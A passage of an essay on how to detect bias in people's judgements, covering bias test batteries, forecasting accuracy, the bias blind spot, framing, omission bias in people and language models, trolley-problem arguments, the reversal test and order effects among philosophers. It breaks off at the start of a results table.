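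Aczel and colleagues tested whether two tests of the same bias agree. They wrote two versions of a battery covering thirteen biases and gave each of 1,279 people one of them. Psychologists often use Cronbach's alpha to judge whether the items in a test belong together. It is close to 1 when they do and close to 0 when they don't. The two versions had alphas of .37 and .23, and the biases grouped together differently in each. The researchers then gave three published versions of seven tasks to 527 English speakers, and the alphas were even lower. One of these tasks tests whether people realise that small samples are less dependable than large ones. On this task, 28 per cent of people answered one version correctly, 17 per cent another and 82 per cent the third.

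Even a single named bias may be several independent dispositions. *On a generality of confirmation bias* reports nine measures of that bias because psychologists don't know whether it is one disposition or several. In *Dimensions of Decision Making*, Ceschi et al. (2019) complain that earlier studies used too few bias tasks to settle how biases relate to one another, and based their conclusions more on theory than on evidence.

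The results conflict less than they seem to. Half of the A-DMC tasks, such as following a rule for choosing a DVD player, measure something closer to skill than to bias, and people with high general ability tend to do well on all of them. The guide from UBC Sauder gives a correlation of .61 between the A-DMC total and Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test. General ability probably explains much of the single factor. A doctor's score on the pesticide item is therefore poor evidence about whether he will keep spending money on a failing project, or even about whether wording will sway his decisions on a ward.

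### Whether the scores predict good judgement

People who do well on puzzles may still make poor decisions in life. To test this, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked 360 people in Pittsburgh, aged 18 to 88, which of 41 bad outcomes they had experienced in the previous ten years, ranging from bankruptcy to blisters from sunburn. For most outcomes, they first asked whether the person had been in a position to suffer it, so that someone who had never booked a flight got no credit for never missing one. People with higher A-DMC scores reported fewer of the outcomes that could have happened to them. The correlation was .29, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability.

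Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015), in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, found that 33 of the 41 outcomes were less common among people in the upper half of A-DMC scores. But those people were more likely to have run up over $5,000 in credit card debt and to have got lost while driving. Higher scorers also tended to be better off (r = .52), and money spares people some hard decisions and protects them from the results of bad ones. Controlling for age and social position weakened most of the links between scores and outcomes, but the overall link remained. Participants reported all the outcomes themselves, and some outcomes, such as divorce, may have been the best choice available.

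This link is hard to attribute to lower bias in particular, because the total A-DMC score combines resistance to bias with skill. *Decision-making competence*, an overview of the research, suggests that the score may also reflect motivation, emotional control and experience. Parker and colleagues compared 30-year-olds' scores with their backgrounds, thinking styles and past risky behaviour, and most of the correlations were no longer statistically significant once they controlled for cognitive ability.

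Forecasting is a better test, because we eventually learn who was right. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 volunteers in a two-year tournament run for the American intelligence services. The questions covered 199 events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date. The organisers used the Brier score, which takes the difference between the probability given to each possible outcome and 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't, then adds up the squares of these differences. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 75 per cent chance scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125 if it happens. The volunteers averaged 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who always treats every outcome as equally likely.

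Before each season the volunteers completed a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, which means weighing evidence without favouring one's own side. Their scores had a correlation of only .10 with accuracy, compared with .22 for both intelligence and political knowledge. Two related measures, a dislike of unanswered questions and a preference for one big theory over many small ones, had no significant correlation with accuracy. The link with open-mindedness might be stronger in a more varied group, since these volunteers rated themselves at 5.9 out of 7 on average. These self-ratings also may not match how open-minded the volunteers actually were.

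The table converts each of the main correlations into the chance that, of two randomly chosen people, the one who scores higher on one measure also does better on the other.

| Measure | Compared with | Correlation | Chance that the ranking holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-DMC total | Raven's matrices | .61 | 71% |
| Total score at 19 | Total score at 30 | .50 | 67% |
| A-DMC total | Avoiding bad life outcomes | .29 | 59% |
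| Intelligence | Forecasting accuracy | .22 | 57% |
| Political knowledge | Forecasting accuracy | .22 | 57% |
| Resistance to framing at 19 | Resistance to framing at 30 | .17 | 55% |
| Open-minded thinking | Forecasting accuracy | .10 | 53% |

Expertise is not a safe substitute for testing a reasoner for bias. Mellers and colleagues cite an experiment by Reyna and others in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to framing than college students. Similarly, a doctor's long experience would not show that his judgements are unaffected by how a question is worded.

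### Whether training carries over

Ruth has little reason to prefer a doctor who has taken a course that only describes biases, because telling people about biases does little to reduce them. Researchers have therefore developed exercises and video games that let players make biased choices and then explain what went wrong, and these can have lasting effects. In one experiment, a game reduced confirmation bias both immediately and eight weeks later, while a professionally made training video had no effect on it.

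It is hard to show that training against bias makes people less biased outside the training itself. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched for studies that either tested people again after at least two weeks or looked for transfer, by measuring people's behaviour without their knowledge in a realistic setting unlike the training. Asking similar test questions, or asking people how they would behave, did not count as transfer. Only twelve studies qualified. All of them had retested people after a delay, most with good results, but only one had looked for transfer, and it found some signs of it. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

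The results of the forecasting tournament are more encouraging. The organisers randomly chose some volunteers for training in probability that included warnings about wishful thinking, confirmation bias and hindsight bias. Training had a correlation of .17 with accuracy on real events, compared with .30 for working in a team. However, the course also taught people to look up how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates, so nobody can say how much of the improvement from training came from reduced bias.

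Training also makes test scores harder to interpret. A doctor who has practised on framing puzzles may do well on the next one because it is familiar, without being less biased in other decisions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2025) distinguishes debiasing people from changing the setting in which they decide. Always giving Arden both the survival rate and the death rate would change only the setting. That may be the better policy, but Ruth would learn nothing from it about how he would advise her on the phone.

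### Why asking people does not help

Asking each doctor whether wording sways him may not help Ruth, because people tend to see themselves as less biased than others. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this tendency the bias blind spot in 2002. In their surveys, people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, than their classmates and than fellow travellers at an airport. The researchers then told those who had rated themselves better than average that most people do so, and explained how this could have affected their answers. Participants still tended to insist that their ratings had been accurate.

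Psychologists usually measure the bias blind spot by describing a bias and asking people how much they show it and how much the average person does. Mandel, Collins and colleagues, in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, used a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who rates himself 2 and the average respondent 5 has a blind spot of 3. This gap isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who is less prone to framing than most people would be right to say so. The error is visible only in a group, because its members can't all be less biased than their average.

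Self-ratings are unlikely to help Ruth tell which reasoner is less biased. In *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) studied the tendency to rate oneself as less biased than others. They compared self-ratings with performance on classic bias tasks and found that people without this blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves. People with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, larger blind spots. A New Yorker article took this to mean that clever people are more biased. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects this mistake by pointing out that, according to the paper itself, most biases other than the blind spot are less common among people of higher ability.

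A denial of bias is therefore nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose nine in ten doctors who are easily swayed by wording would deny it, as would nine in ten of those who aren't. Then a denial doesn't change the odds that Ruth's doctor is easily swayed. Kelly argues that introspection is a biased way of looking for one's own biases, because it misses real ones far more often than it reports imaginary ones. In principle, this should make a confession more informative than a denial, just as Dale's verdicts are more informative when they go against his leaning. But West and colleagues' results suggest that people who readily admit to a bias are no better at resisting it. Some of the training games reduce the blind spot for weeks, and this may likewise make players more modest without making them less biased.

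### When each side calls the other biased

Opinions about other people's biases have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the observer's own view of the cases. Suppose a medical ethicist has discussed twenty families who refused treatment for a relative, and has judged eighteen of the refusals permissible and two wrong. Ruth agrees with every verdict. Greta thinks that only eight of those eighteen refusals were permissible, so she counts ten mistakes, all in the same direction, and calls the ethicist biased. Ruth thinks that the ethicist has made no mistakes and that Greta has made ten, all in the direction of too much treatment.

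Kelly argues that attributions of bias generally follow from the accuser's other beliefs. On his definition of bias, people who disagree about which answers are correct will also disagree about who systematically departs from them. Two people can therefore accuse each other of bias without either being dishonest or careless. Kelly thinks this also explains the bias blind spot better than the usual psychological account, that people naively assume they see things as they are. To see my own opinions on a subject as systematically mistaken, I would have to think them wrong while still holding them.

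In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argues that dismissing people's disagreement because they are biased, which he calls "debunking", protects our beliefs less often than we suppose. To dismiss Ruth's disagreement this way, Greta needs good reason to think both that Ruth is biased and that she herself is not just as biased. The research on the blind spot gives Greta grounds to distrust her own impression that she is less biased.

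Greta would be arguing in a circle if her only evidence of Ruth's bias were Ruth's wrong answers, since the sisters disagree about which answers are wrong. She could instead point out that Ruth dreads months of nursing their father, which is a reason to suspect bias whichever sister is right about the operation. But if Greta lives abroad and won't be nursing him, Ruth can reply that insisting on the operation is easy for her. Both charges are reasonable, but neither shows which sister's interests have distorted her judgement more.

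If each sister has as much reason to suspect herself as the other, perhaps both should suspend judgement, or at least become much less confident. Kelly disagrees. He claims that an unbiased person is, all else equal, better placed to resist such doubts than a biased one, even if their situations feel the same from the inside. He relies on externalism, the view that whether a person knows something can depend on facts she is unaware of, such as whether her way of forming beliefs is reliable. He also suspects that people with accurate views on a subject will tend to judge other people and sources on it accurately and so learn more from them, while people with biased views will choose worse sources and drift further from the truth.

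A critic of Kelly's book replies that this makes the unbiased person more reliable but not more rational. The critic imagines a man who was born with an internal compass but doesn't know it. At a party, the other guests blindfold him, spin him round and ask him to point north. He gets it right ten times out of ten, but nobody tells him. From his point of view he is guessing, so he is no more rational in believing that he is pointing north than an ordinary guest who happens to guess right.

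The disagreement is about whether rationality depends only on what is available to the thinker. If it does, the critic is right, and the unbiased sister has no advantage until she has some evidence that she is unbiased. If reliability can contribute to rationality directly, Kelly's claim stands, but neither sister can tell from it whether it applies to her. The biased sister will be just as sure that she is the one entitled to hold firm. Kelly accepts that what we know about the blind spot makes the problem harder for externalists too.

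The other guests, however, have seen the man give ten correct answers out of ten, which is excellent evidence that his sense of direction is reliable. They don't need to know how it works or what he thinks of it.

### Evidence that does not assume who is right

The guests' evidence is good because they can check where north is without relying on the man. Evidence about which sister is less biased is independent in the same way if we can gather it without first deciding whether the operation should go ahead. It cannot come from either sister's confidence, her description of herself or the other sister's opinion of her.

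One source of evidence is a record of past judgements on questions that now have an agreed answer. The record need not be very long. Mellers and colleagues picked out the hundred best and hundred worst forecasters after the first twenty-five questions of a forecasting tournament, of which the volunteers had attempted fifteen on average. Over the rest of the two years studied, the groups remained, on average, more than half a standard deviation apart. Learning about bias in particular also requires looking at the direction of the errors.

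Many questions, most obviously moral ones, never receive an agreed answer. A tester can still change a detail that both sides accept as irrelevant and see whether the judgement changes, as consistency tests on moral cases do. For instance, a friend could give Ruth and Greta reports of two invented medical studies with identical methods, one favouring the operation and the other opposing it, and ask how well each study was designed. If Greta praises the design only when the result suits her and Ruth rates both designs alike, that counts against Greta even if she is right about their father.

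The direction of the changes separates bias from noise. Suppose Ruth gives Arden a set of paired questions like the pesticide item, and his answer changes in eight pairs. In seven of the eight, he is keener on the operation when he hears about survivors, as she predicted. If the changes were only noise, equally likely to go either way, at least seven would go the predicted way with a probability of 9 in 256, or about 3.5 per cent. If a colleague also changed eight answers but split them four and four, Ruth would have no evidence that wording pushes him in a consistent direction, though she might worry that his answers are erratic.

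The questions should also resemble the ones that matter to Ruth. Performance varies so much between biases, and even between versions of a single task, that a doctor's answers about operations on elderly patients are better evidence for her than his answers about pesticides. She and Greta should agree on the test before either sees the results, because whoever does worse will easily find flaws in it. They would also have to choose which details to vary, so they won't test for a bias that neither of them thinks of. For example, if both sisters undervalue the extra years because their father is old, they can pass every test they set each other.

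## What counts as bias in a moral judgement

Ruth can't find bias in her friends' moral advice by checking it against the outcome, as she could with a forecaster's predictions. Even if her father has the operation and recovers well, she may still wonder whether it was right to put him through it. To find a bias, she has to catch a friend responding to something that shouldn't matter. That requires her to know what shouldn't matter, which is partly a moral question.

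Some answers to that question are less controversial than others. Nearly everybody accepts that what Ruth ought to do can't depend on which of two accurate descriptions of the operation she has read. But many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and most would say a daughter may care more about her father than about a stranger.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between two programmes. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose A.

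Another group of 155 students read the same story with the options described in terms of deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose C, although saving 200 of 600 people seems equivalent to losing 400. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

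They explain the reversal by the way people value gains and losses. Each further life saved adds a little less to how good an outcome seems, and each further death adds less to how bad it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth only 8.2, so the sure option looks better. But 400 certain deaths feel like a loss of 20, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels like a loss of 16.3, so the gamble looks better. The person values lives in the same way in both cases, but her preference reverses because the wording has changed the point from which she counts gains and losses.

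Tversky and Kahneman compare describing a choice in different ways to looking at two mountains from different places. One mountain may look taller from the village and the other from the pass, but their heights stay the same. In their view, a rational preference likewise should not reverse when the description changes.

### How inconsistency limits accuracy

If the same option is correct in both wordings, the students' average accuracy across the two was at most 53 per cent, whichever option that is. If the sure option is correct, 72 per cent of students were right in one group and 22 per cent in the other, an average of 47 per cent. If the gamble is correct, 28 per cent were right in one group and 78 per cent in the other, an average of 53 per cent.

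Part of this limit comes from ordinary disagreement. If 47 per cent of students had chosen the sure option under both wordings, the limit would still be 53 per cent, with no framing effect at all. To isolate what the wording contributes, let *p* and *q* be the shares of people who give a particular answer under the two wordings. The average error is then one of the following:

- (*p* + *q*)/2 if that answer is wrong
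- [(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)]/2 if that answer is right

The sum of two numbers that aren't negative is never smaller than the difference between them. The difference between *p* and *q* is also the difference between 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*. So in either case

average error ≥ |*p* − *q*|/2

In the disease problem the gap is 50 percentage points, so the average error must be at least 25 per cent, however much the students agree within each group. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently had they read the other wording, and each of them would be right under only one wording. The 25 per cent figure assumes that people meet both wordings equally often. If only one description in ten mentioned deaths, the minimum would fall to 5 per cent.

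The limit applies to individuals too. Suppose Ruth asks Arden many yes-or-no questions, each in two versions that have the same right answer. If his answers to the two versions differ, one is right and the other is wrong. If they match, both are right or both are wrong.

| Share of pairs on which the answer changes | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
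| 30% | 15% | 85% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Birch, who never changes his answer, may be right or wrong about everything. Arden's inconsistency guarantees him some correct answers, because he can't be wrong about both halves of a pair when he answers them differently.

Consistency therefore makes a judge more accurate only if he is right more often than not. Arden changes his answer on 30 per cent of pairs and is right half the time on those, while Birch answers every pair consistently. If both men are right about 80 per cent of the pairs they answer consistently, Arden's accuracy is 71 per cent and Birch's is 80. If they are right about only 40 per cent of those pairs, Arden's accuracy is 43 per cent and Birch's is 40.

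Ruth also can't use the test to decide which of Arden's two answers to keep. Occasionally, other evidence shows which answer is wrong. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices about money at once. In one, 84 per cent preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000. In the other, 87 per cent preferred a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, these popular choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two less popular options together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When another group was offered the combined gambles, all 86 people chose the better one, but 73 per cent of those who made the choices separately had picked the worse combination. Very few moral dilemmas contain such clear evidence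 of which answer is wrong.

The limit also assumes that one option is correct and the other is not. Both disease programmes save 200 people on average, so somebody who cares only about the average would think them equally good. If they are equally good, no student chose wrongly, and the limit doesn't apply. The wording would still affect the students' choices, but only by breaking a tie. Ruth should worry more about Arden if his answer also changes when one option is clearly better.

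### Whether the two wordings describe the same choice

A student might also object that the two versions are not equivalent. The description of Program A mentions the 200 people who will be saved but not the other 400, and the description of Program C mentions the 400 who will die but not the other 200. If she reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", A is on average at least as good as the gamble. If she reads "400 people will die" as "at least 400", C is on average no better than the gamble. Someone who reads both sentences this way can sensibly choose A in one version and D in the other.

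The instructions count against this reading, because they describe the estimates as exact. But people often say "I have twenty pounds" when they have twenty-three, and the percentages don't show how many students understood the numbers that way. An experimenter could rule out this reading by stating that 200 people will be saved and 400 will die. The two versions would then differ only in which number came first, so they would no longer test quite the same thing. The pesticide item in the decision-making battery leaves the same reading open, because its sure option mentions only the animals saved or only the animals lost.

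Outside an experiment, wording can also convey information. Arden may reasonably take it as a warning if a surgeon who usually talks about survivors tells him that ten patients in a hundred die. The order of two cases can matter for a similar reason, since the second may remind someone of a point she overlooked in the first. But people who have considered both cases and had a chance to revise their answers have the same information, so any remaining difference between their answers is harder to excuse.

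Some researchers use the judge's own standards, rather than theirs, to decide which factors are irrelevant. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave professional philosophers a version of the disease problem and found that wording influenced their judgements too. They count a factor like this as biasing because they assume philosophers would not endorse it as legitimate on reflection. They also point out that the disease problem calls for a moral judgement because other people's lives are at stake, although psychologists usually treat it as a test of attitudes to risk.

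This standard works for Arden. If Ruth showed him that he favours operations when he hears about survivors, he would probably be embarrassed, and wouldn't defend the pattern as a principle. But the standard doesn't count people's prejudices as biases if they endorse them. A doctor who openly believes that the old deserve less care will endorse the influence of a patient's age, so by his own standards it is not a bias. Ruth would have to argue that he is wrong about morality to call it one.

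### Acts and omissions

Such arguments are hard to avoid when the suspected bias is omission bias, a preference for not acting that persists when the outcomes of acting and not acting are swapped. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of scenarios to detect it in language models, and all eight models tested showed it to some extent. In one pair, somebody finds a severely injured deer. In the first version, a friend will kill the deer to end its suffering only if asked to. In the second, the friend will kill it unless stopped. The table gives the possible pairs of answers.

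| Ask the friend to kill the deer? | Stop the friend from killing it? | What the answers have in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | The deer dies quickly |
| No | Yes | The deer lives on in pain |
| No | No | The person does nothing |
| Yes | Yes | The person intervenes |

Someone who answers "yes" and "no" wants the deer to die, and someone who answers "no" and "yes" wants it to live. Both are consistent about the outcome, and the researchers don't judge which preference is right. They count answering "no" twice as omission bias and answering "yes" twice as action bias. The method needs both questions because a single refusal to have the deer killed could come either from a wish to keep it alive or from a reluctance to get involved.

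The method separates these motives without settling whether the deer should die. But it doesn't show that answering "no" both times is a mistake. Suppose a hiker thinks that she would be responsible for the deer's death if she asked for it, and that she has no right to overrule a friend who has already decided. She would answer "no" both times, for reasons that many people find respectable. The accuracy limit applies only if the right outcome is the same in both versions, and she denies that it is.

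An experimenter could make the hiker's position harder to defend by removing the friend. Suppose that in one case a machine will give the deer a lethal injection only if the hiker switches it on, and in another it will do so unless she switches it off. If she leaves the switch alone in both cases, she can't say that she is deferring to anybody. She has to claim that acting needs a stronger justification than not acting, even when nothing else differs. Consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, deny this. Deontologists hold that some acts can be wrong even when they produce the best outcome, and many would say that killing is worse than letting die. But a deontologist could think that the distinction matters for killing people and not for switching off a machine.

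Lee and colleagues also describe an adviser who recommends letting surgery go ahead if it is already scheduled, but recommends against arranging it if it isn't. The patient and the risks are the same in both cases. If Arden gave Ruth this advice, he could not easily appeal to the wrongness of killing, since nobody is proposing to harm her father. He could say that an existing appointment is evidence that another doctor thought the operation worthwhile. But if Ruth told him a computer had booked it by accident, he would have to find a better reason or change one of his answers.

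The dispute is also about how much the distinction between acts and omissions matters. Suppose Ruth's neighbour refuses to press a button that would cause one death and prevent two. She may be following a defensible principle. If she would also refuse when pressing it would prevent a million deaths, or when it would spare one person a mild headache by giving another an even milder one, more people would suspect that she simply dislikes acting. Someone who thinks harmful omissions are less bad than harmful acts can still believe that people give the difference too much weight, and the excess weight would be a bias.

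### Physical closeness

Philosophers have argued about whether a similar suspicion discredits much of ordinary morality. In their usual example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. In one version, the driver can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. In the other, a bystander on a footbridge can stop it only by pushing a very large stranger to his death on the track. Most people approve of turning the trolley but not of pushing the stranger, though each act would kill one person and save five.

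The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered cases like these. They concluded that emotional processes produce typically deontological judgements, such as the judgement that it is wrong to push the stranger, while slower, less emotional processes produce typically consequentialist ones. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer then argued that we should distrust the deontological judgements. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, sets out the best version of their argument roughly as follows:

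1. The emotional processes behind deontological judgements respond to whether a harm is personal, as a push is.
2. Whether a harm is personal makes no moral difference.
3. So these processes respond to something morally irrelevant.
4. So deontological judgements, unlike consequentialist ones, carry no weight.

Singer (2005) supports the argument with an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so we inherited a strong reaction against that kind of violence. He argues that it makes no moral difference whether a killer used a method available a million years ago or one invented in the last two centuries.

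Berker replies that the argument depends on its second step, the moral premise, and that the brain scans add no support. The argument is just as plausible without the word "emotional". If anything discredits the judgements, it is that they respond to something irrelevant, and no scan can show that a feature of the world is irrelevant. He also rejects simpler versions of the argument. Evolution presumably shaped our consequentialist judgements as well as our deontological ones, so its influence can't count against the deontological ones in particular. We also can't dismiss them as the products of crude mental shortcuts. Psychologists can call a shortcut in arithmetic or probability unreliable because they know the right answers, but in ethics the right answers are in dispute.

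He doubts the first step as well. Greene's team had classed a harm as personal if the agent creates a new threat that does serious bodily harm to a particular person. The philosopher Frances Kamm had already described a counterexample, in which five people sit on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley, and pushing the tray would swing them to safety but crush a bystander. The push would be personal by the team's definition, yet Kamm thinks it permissible. Greene later conceded that the definition didn't work. Once somebody finds the feature that does explain our judgements, we may no longer think it irrelevant. The difference between creating a new threat to someone and redirecting an existing one is much harder to dismiss than closeness.

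A later experiment by Greene's team shows how hard it can be to find that feature. The team concluded that people object to intentional harm when the agent's own muscles deliver the force. But Berker points out that the team's data suggested another explanation, because people who wouldn't assume the plan was certain to save the five also tended to condemn it. If they condemned the push because it might not work, they were responding to something any consequentialist would consider relevant.

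Even if the first three steps are sound, the last doesn't follow, because a deontologist can bring the same charge against consequentialist judgements. She can say that they ignore something relevant, such as the fact that the stranger is a separate person and the five workmen's gain doesn't compensate him for his loss. We would then have to ask again which factors matter. More generally, whether failing to respond to a factor is a bias depends on whether that factor matters, so a judge who treats every case alike may be impartial or may be missing a distinction.

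Berker's reply is compatible with a more modest use of psychology. Butterfill's *Lecture 06*, a handout on moral psychology, quotes Kumar and Campbell's claim that experiments can indicate that what explains our different responses to similar cases does not justify them. Someone may sincerely believe that she objects to pushing the stranger because it uses him as a means. In a variant that Schwitzgebel and Cushman used, the agent drops the victim onto the track by pulling a lever that opens a trapdoor. This uses him as a means just as much as a push does, but without physical contact. If she condemned the push and approved of the trapdoor, her stated reason would not explain the difference between her answers.

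She would then have a problem by her own standards, since Berker himself says that no reasonable philosopher thinks it matters whether one harms somebody with bare hands or from a distance. She would have learnt something about herself from the experiment that she couldn't have learnt by thinking about ethics, but she still wouldn't know whether she had been too hard on the push or too easy on the trapdoor. The experiment might also explain only part of her reaction. According to Schwitzgebel and Cushman, earlier research found that ordinary people's judgements depend both on physical contact and on whether a death is a means or a side effect, and many deontologists defend the second distinction.

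Greene (2014) later put the argument differently in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, while still maintaining that a better understanding of moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, summarises this version as the claim that we should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic emotion when a problem is unfamiliar, and that consequentialist judgements come from conscious reasoning. Dale criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity. Another difficulty is that automatic reactions deserve trust on familiar problems only if experience has corrected them. Experience corrects a driver who brakes too late, but it is less clear what would correct someone whose moral reactions are mistaken, especially if everybody around her shares them.

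### Favouring one's own family

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug that both Ruth's father and Mr Hale need. Ruth thinks her father should have it, and Mr Hale's daughter thinks hers should. An impartial consequentialist would say the right recipient doesn't depend on who is choosing. If so, the daughters can't both be right. When each chooses her own father, they are right half the time on average, which is what the formula gives when *p* is 100 per cent and *q* is zero. But if each daughter has a special duty to her own father, both may be right to try to get the drug for him, and the formula doesn't apply.

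Ruth can still check whether she is making an exception for herself. If she thinks Mr Hale's daughter is as entitled to plead for him as Ruth is to plead for her own father, she is applying one rule to both families, though the rule lets her favour her father over Mr Hale. If she thinks only her own pleading is legitimate, she needs to point to some difference between the cases other than that one of the men is her father. This check doesn't establish whether the rule is a good one.

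People who defend loyalty to family usually accept that it has limits. If Ruth were the pharmacist who allocates the drug, most of them would say that she should ignore that one patient is her father, or let a colleague decide. What counts as bias depends on a person's role, as it does for Frieda, who may be certain of the defendant's guilt as a witness but not as a judge.

Whether Ruth is biased also depends on what she is judging. Even if she is entitled to give her father's life extra weight, she is biased by anyone's standards if her love for him makes her overestimate the drug's chance of working. Someone who wants to criticise her choice may therefore do better to examine her beliefs about the drug than to argue about whether she should favour her father, since doctors can check those beliefs against what happens to other patients.

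### The reversal test

Another suspected bias is the tendency to favour things as they are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They describe an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had, though about half had probably received the gift they liked less. Keeping the gift may not be a mistake, since people can grow attached to a mug.

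They find it harder to explain away a survey of California electricity customers, one group of whom had a much more reliable supply than the other. Both groups chose among the same combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the customers with the more reliable supply preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among the customers with the less reliable supply, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it, and only 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable service.

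Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect status quo bias in moral arguments. When someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall, we ask her whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad overall. If she thinks it would, she has to explain why the present amount is better than a little more or a little less. If she can't, we have reason to suspect the bias.

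Their main example is a safe and affordable way of making people more intelligent. Many people think that its consequences would be bad on balance, but few of them would welcome a safe way of making people less intelligent. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad must think that the present average level of intelligence is better than the levels just above and below it. At most levels, a small change in one direction would make the consequences better, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if our present level were an exception. Someone who believes that it is should be able to say why.

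Bostrom and Ord apply the same reasoning to the length of human life. The US President's Council on Bioethics had expressed misgivings about much longer lives. It also said that it would not favour shorter ones, though it denied that the present average was ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the Council thinks both longer and shorter maximum lifespans would be worse, it should give an argument for that view.

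Sometimes there is a good reason to oppose both an increase and a decrease. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to the best one, because natural selection would have removed ratios that worked worse. Bostrom and Ord don't think this argument works for intelligence. We live very differently from our ancestors, and natural selection favours traits that spread our genes, whether or not they make our lives go well. People also adjust many quantities deliberately. A doctor who has spent a month finding the right dose of a painkiller for Ruth's father can reject both a higher and a lower dose without being biased, because he chose the present dose for working better than slightly higher or lower ones.

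The difficulty of changing can also be a reason to keep the current level, even when a different one would have been better from the start. Bostrom and Ord accept that this may justify the United States in keeping its old units of measurement. Making everybody four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit. Risk can also justify caution, provided the possible losses outweigh the possible gains.

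Equality is a less obvious exception. If Ruth earns the average income, making her either richer or poorer will make society slightly less equal, so equality is already at a peak. The test is also less conclusive for large changes. A wide range is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one, so a person may consistently favour a slight increase in intelligence while opposing an enormous one.

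Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with several of these defences at once. In it, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, and most people would agree to use it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, and everybody will become more intelligent than before the disaster. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise now, it would probably have been good to use the therapy even without the poison. Someone who decides to let it rise has already taken account of the costs and risks of change.

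Bostrom and Ord infer that if people change their minds after such a test, status quo bias had affected their earlier view. This inference is slightly hasty, because a vivid story about poison may itself sway people. If opponents of enhancement could change the same people's minds back with a story about a disastrous therapy, at least one of the two changes would not be an improvement. To show that the test removes a bias rather than adding an influence, a researcher would need to find that people's answers stop changing once they have heard both stories, in either order.

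The test also assesses only the consequences of a change. In the poisoned town, people become more intelligent if they do nothing, while in an ordinary town they would have to use the therapy. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that someone who thinks acting differs morally from allowing may see a relevant difference between the towns. She could agree that greater intelligence would be good in both and still object to altering people's genes when there is no damage to repair. To show that her objection is a bias, they would have to show that the difference between acting and allowing doesn't matter.

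## Whether freedom from bias is necessary for trustworthy moral judgement

If anybody can judge moral questions without bias, it should be the philosophers who study them for a living. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a global survey of philosophers, found that the vast majority believe that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training contributes to it. Most think the training improves both people's analysis of moral problems and their verdicts, though more agree about the analysis. If freedom from bias is necessary for trustworthy moral judgement, and these experts turn out to be biased about cases they teach every year, then we can't trust them, and the rest of us are unlikely to do better.

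### Philosophers and the order of cases

An order effect occurs when someone's answer changes because of the order in which she sees the cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) looked for order effects in professional philosophers, academics from other fields and people outside universities. The philosophers included 91 people with a doctorate in philosophy and a specialization or competence in ethics.

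All participants read pairs of similar cases and rated how good or bad each action was. In the trolley pair, one person turns the trolley with a switch and another pushes someone into its path. Another pair compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl. A third compared snatching a drowning man's life vest with failing to offer him a spare.

People who read about the push first usually condemned it, and many then condemned using the switch too. People who read about the switch first were more likely to approve of using it, but they still condemned the push. The order therefore affected how many people rated the two trolley cases the same.

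| Group | Same rating, switch first | Same rating, push first |
| --- | --- | --- |
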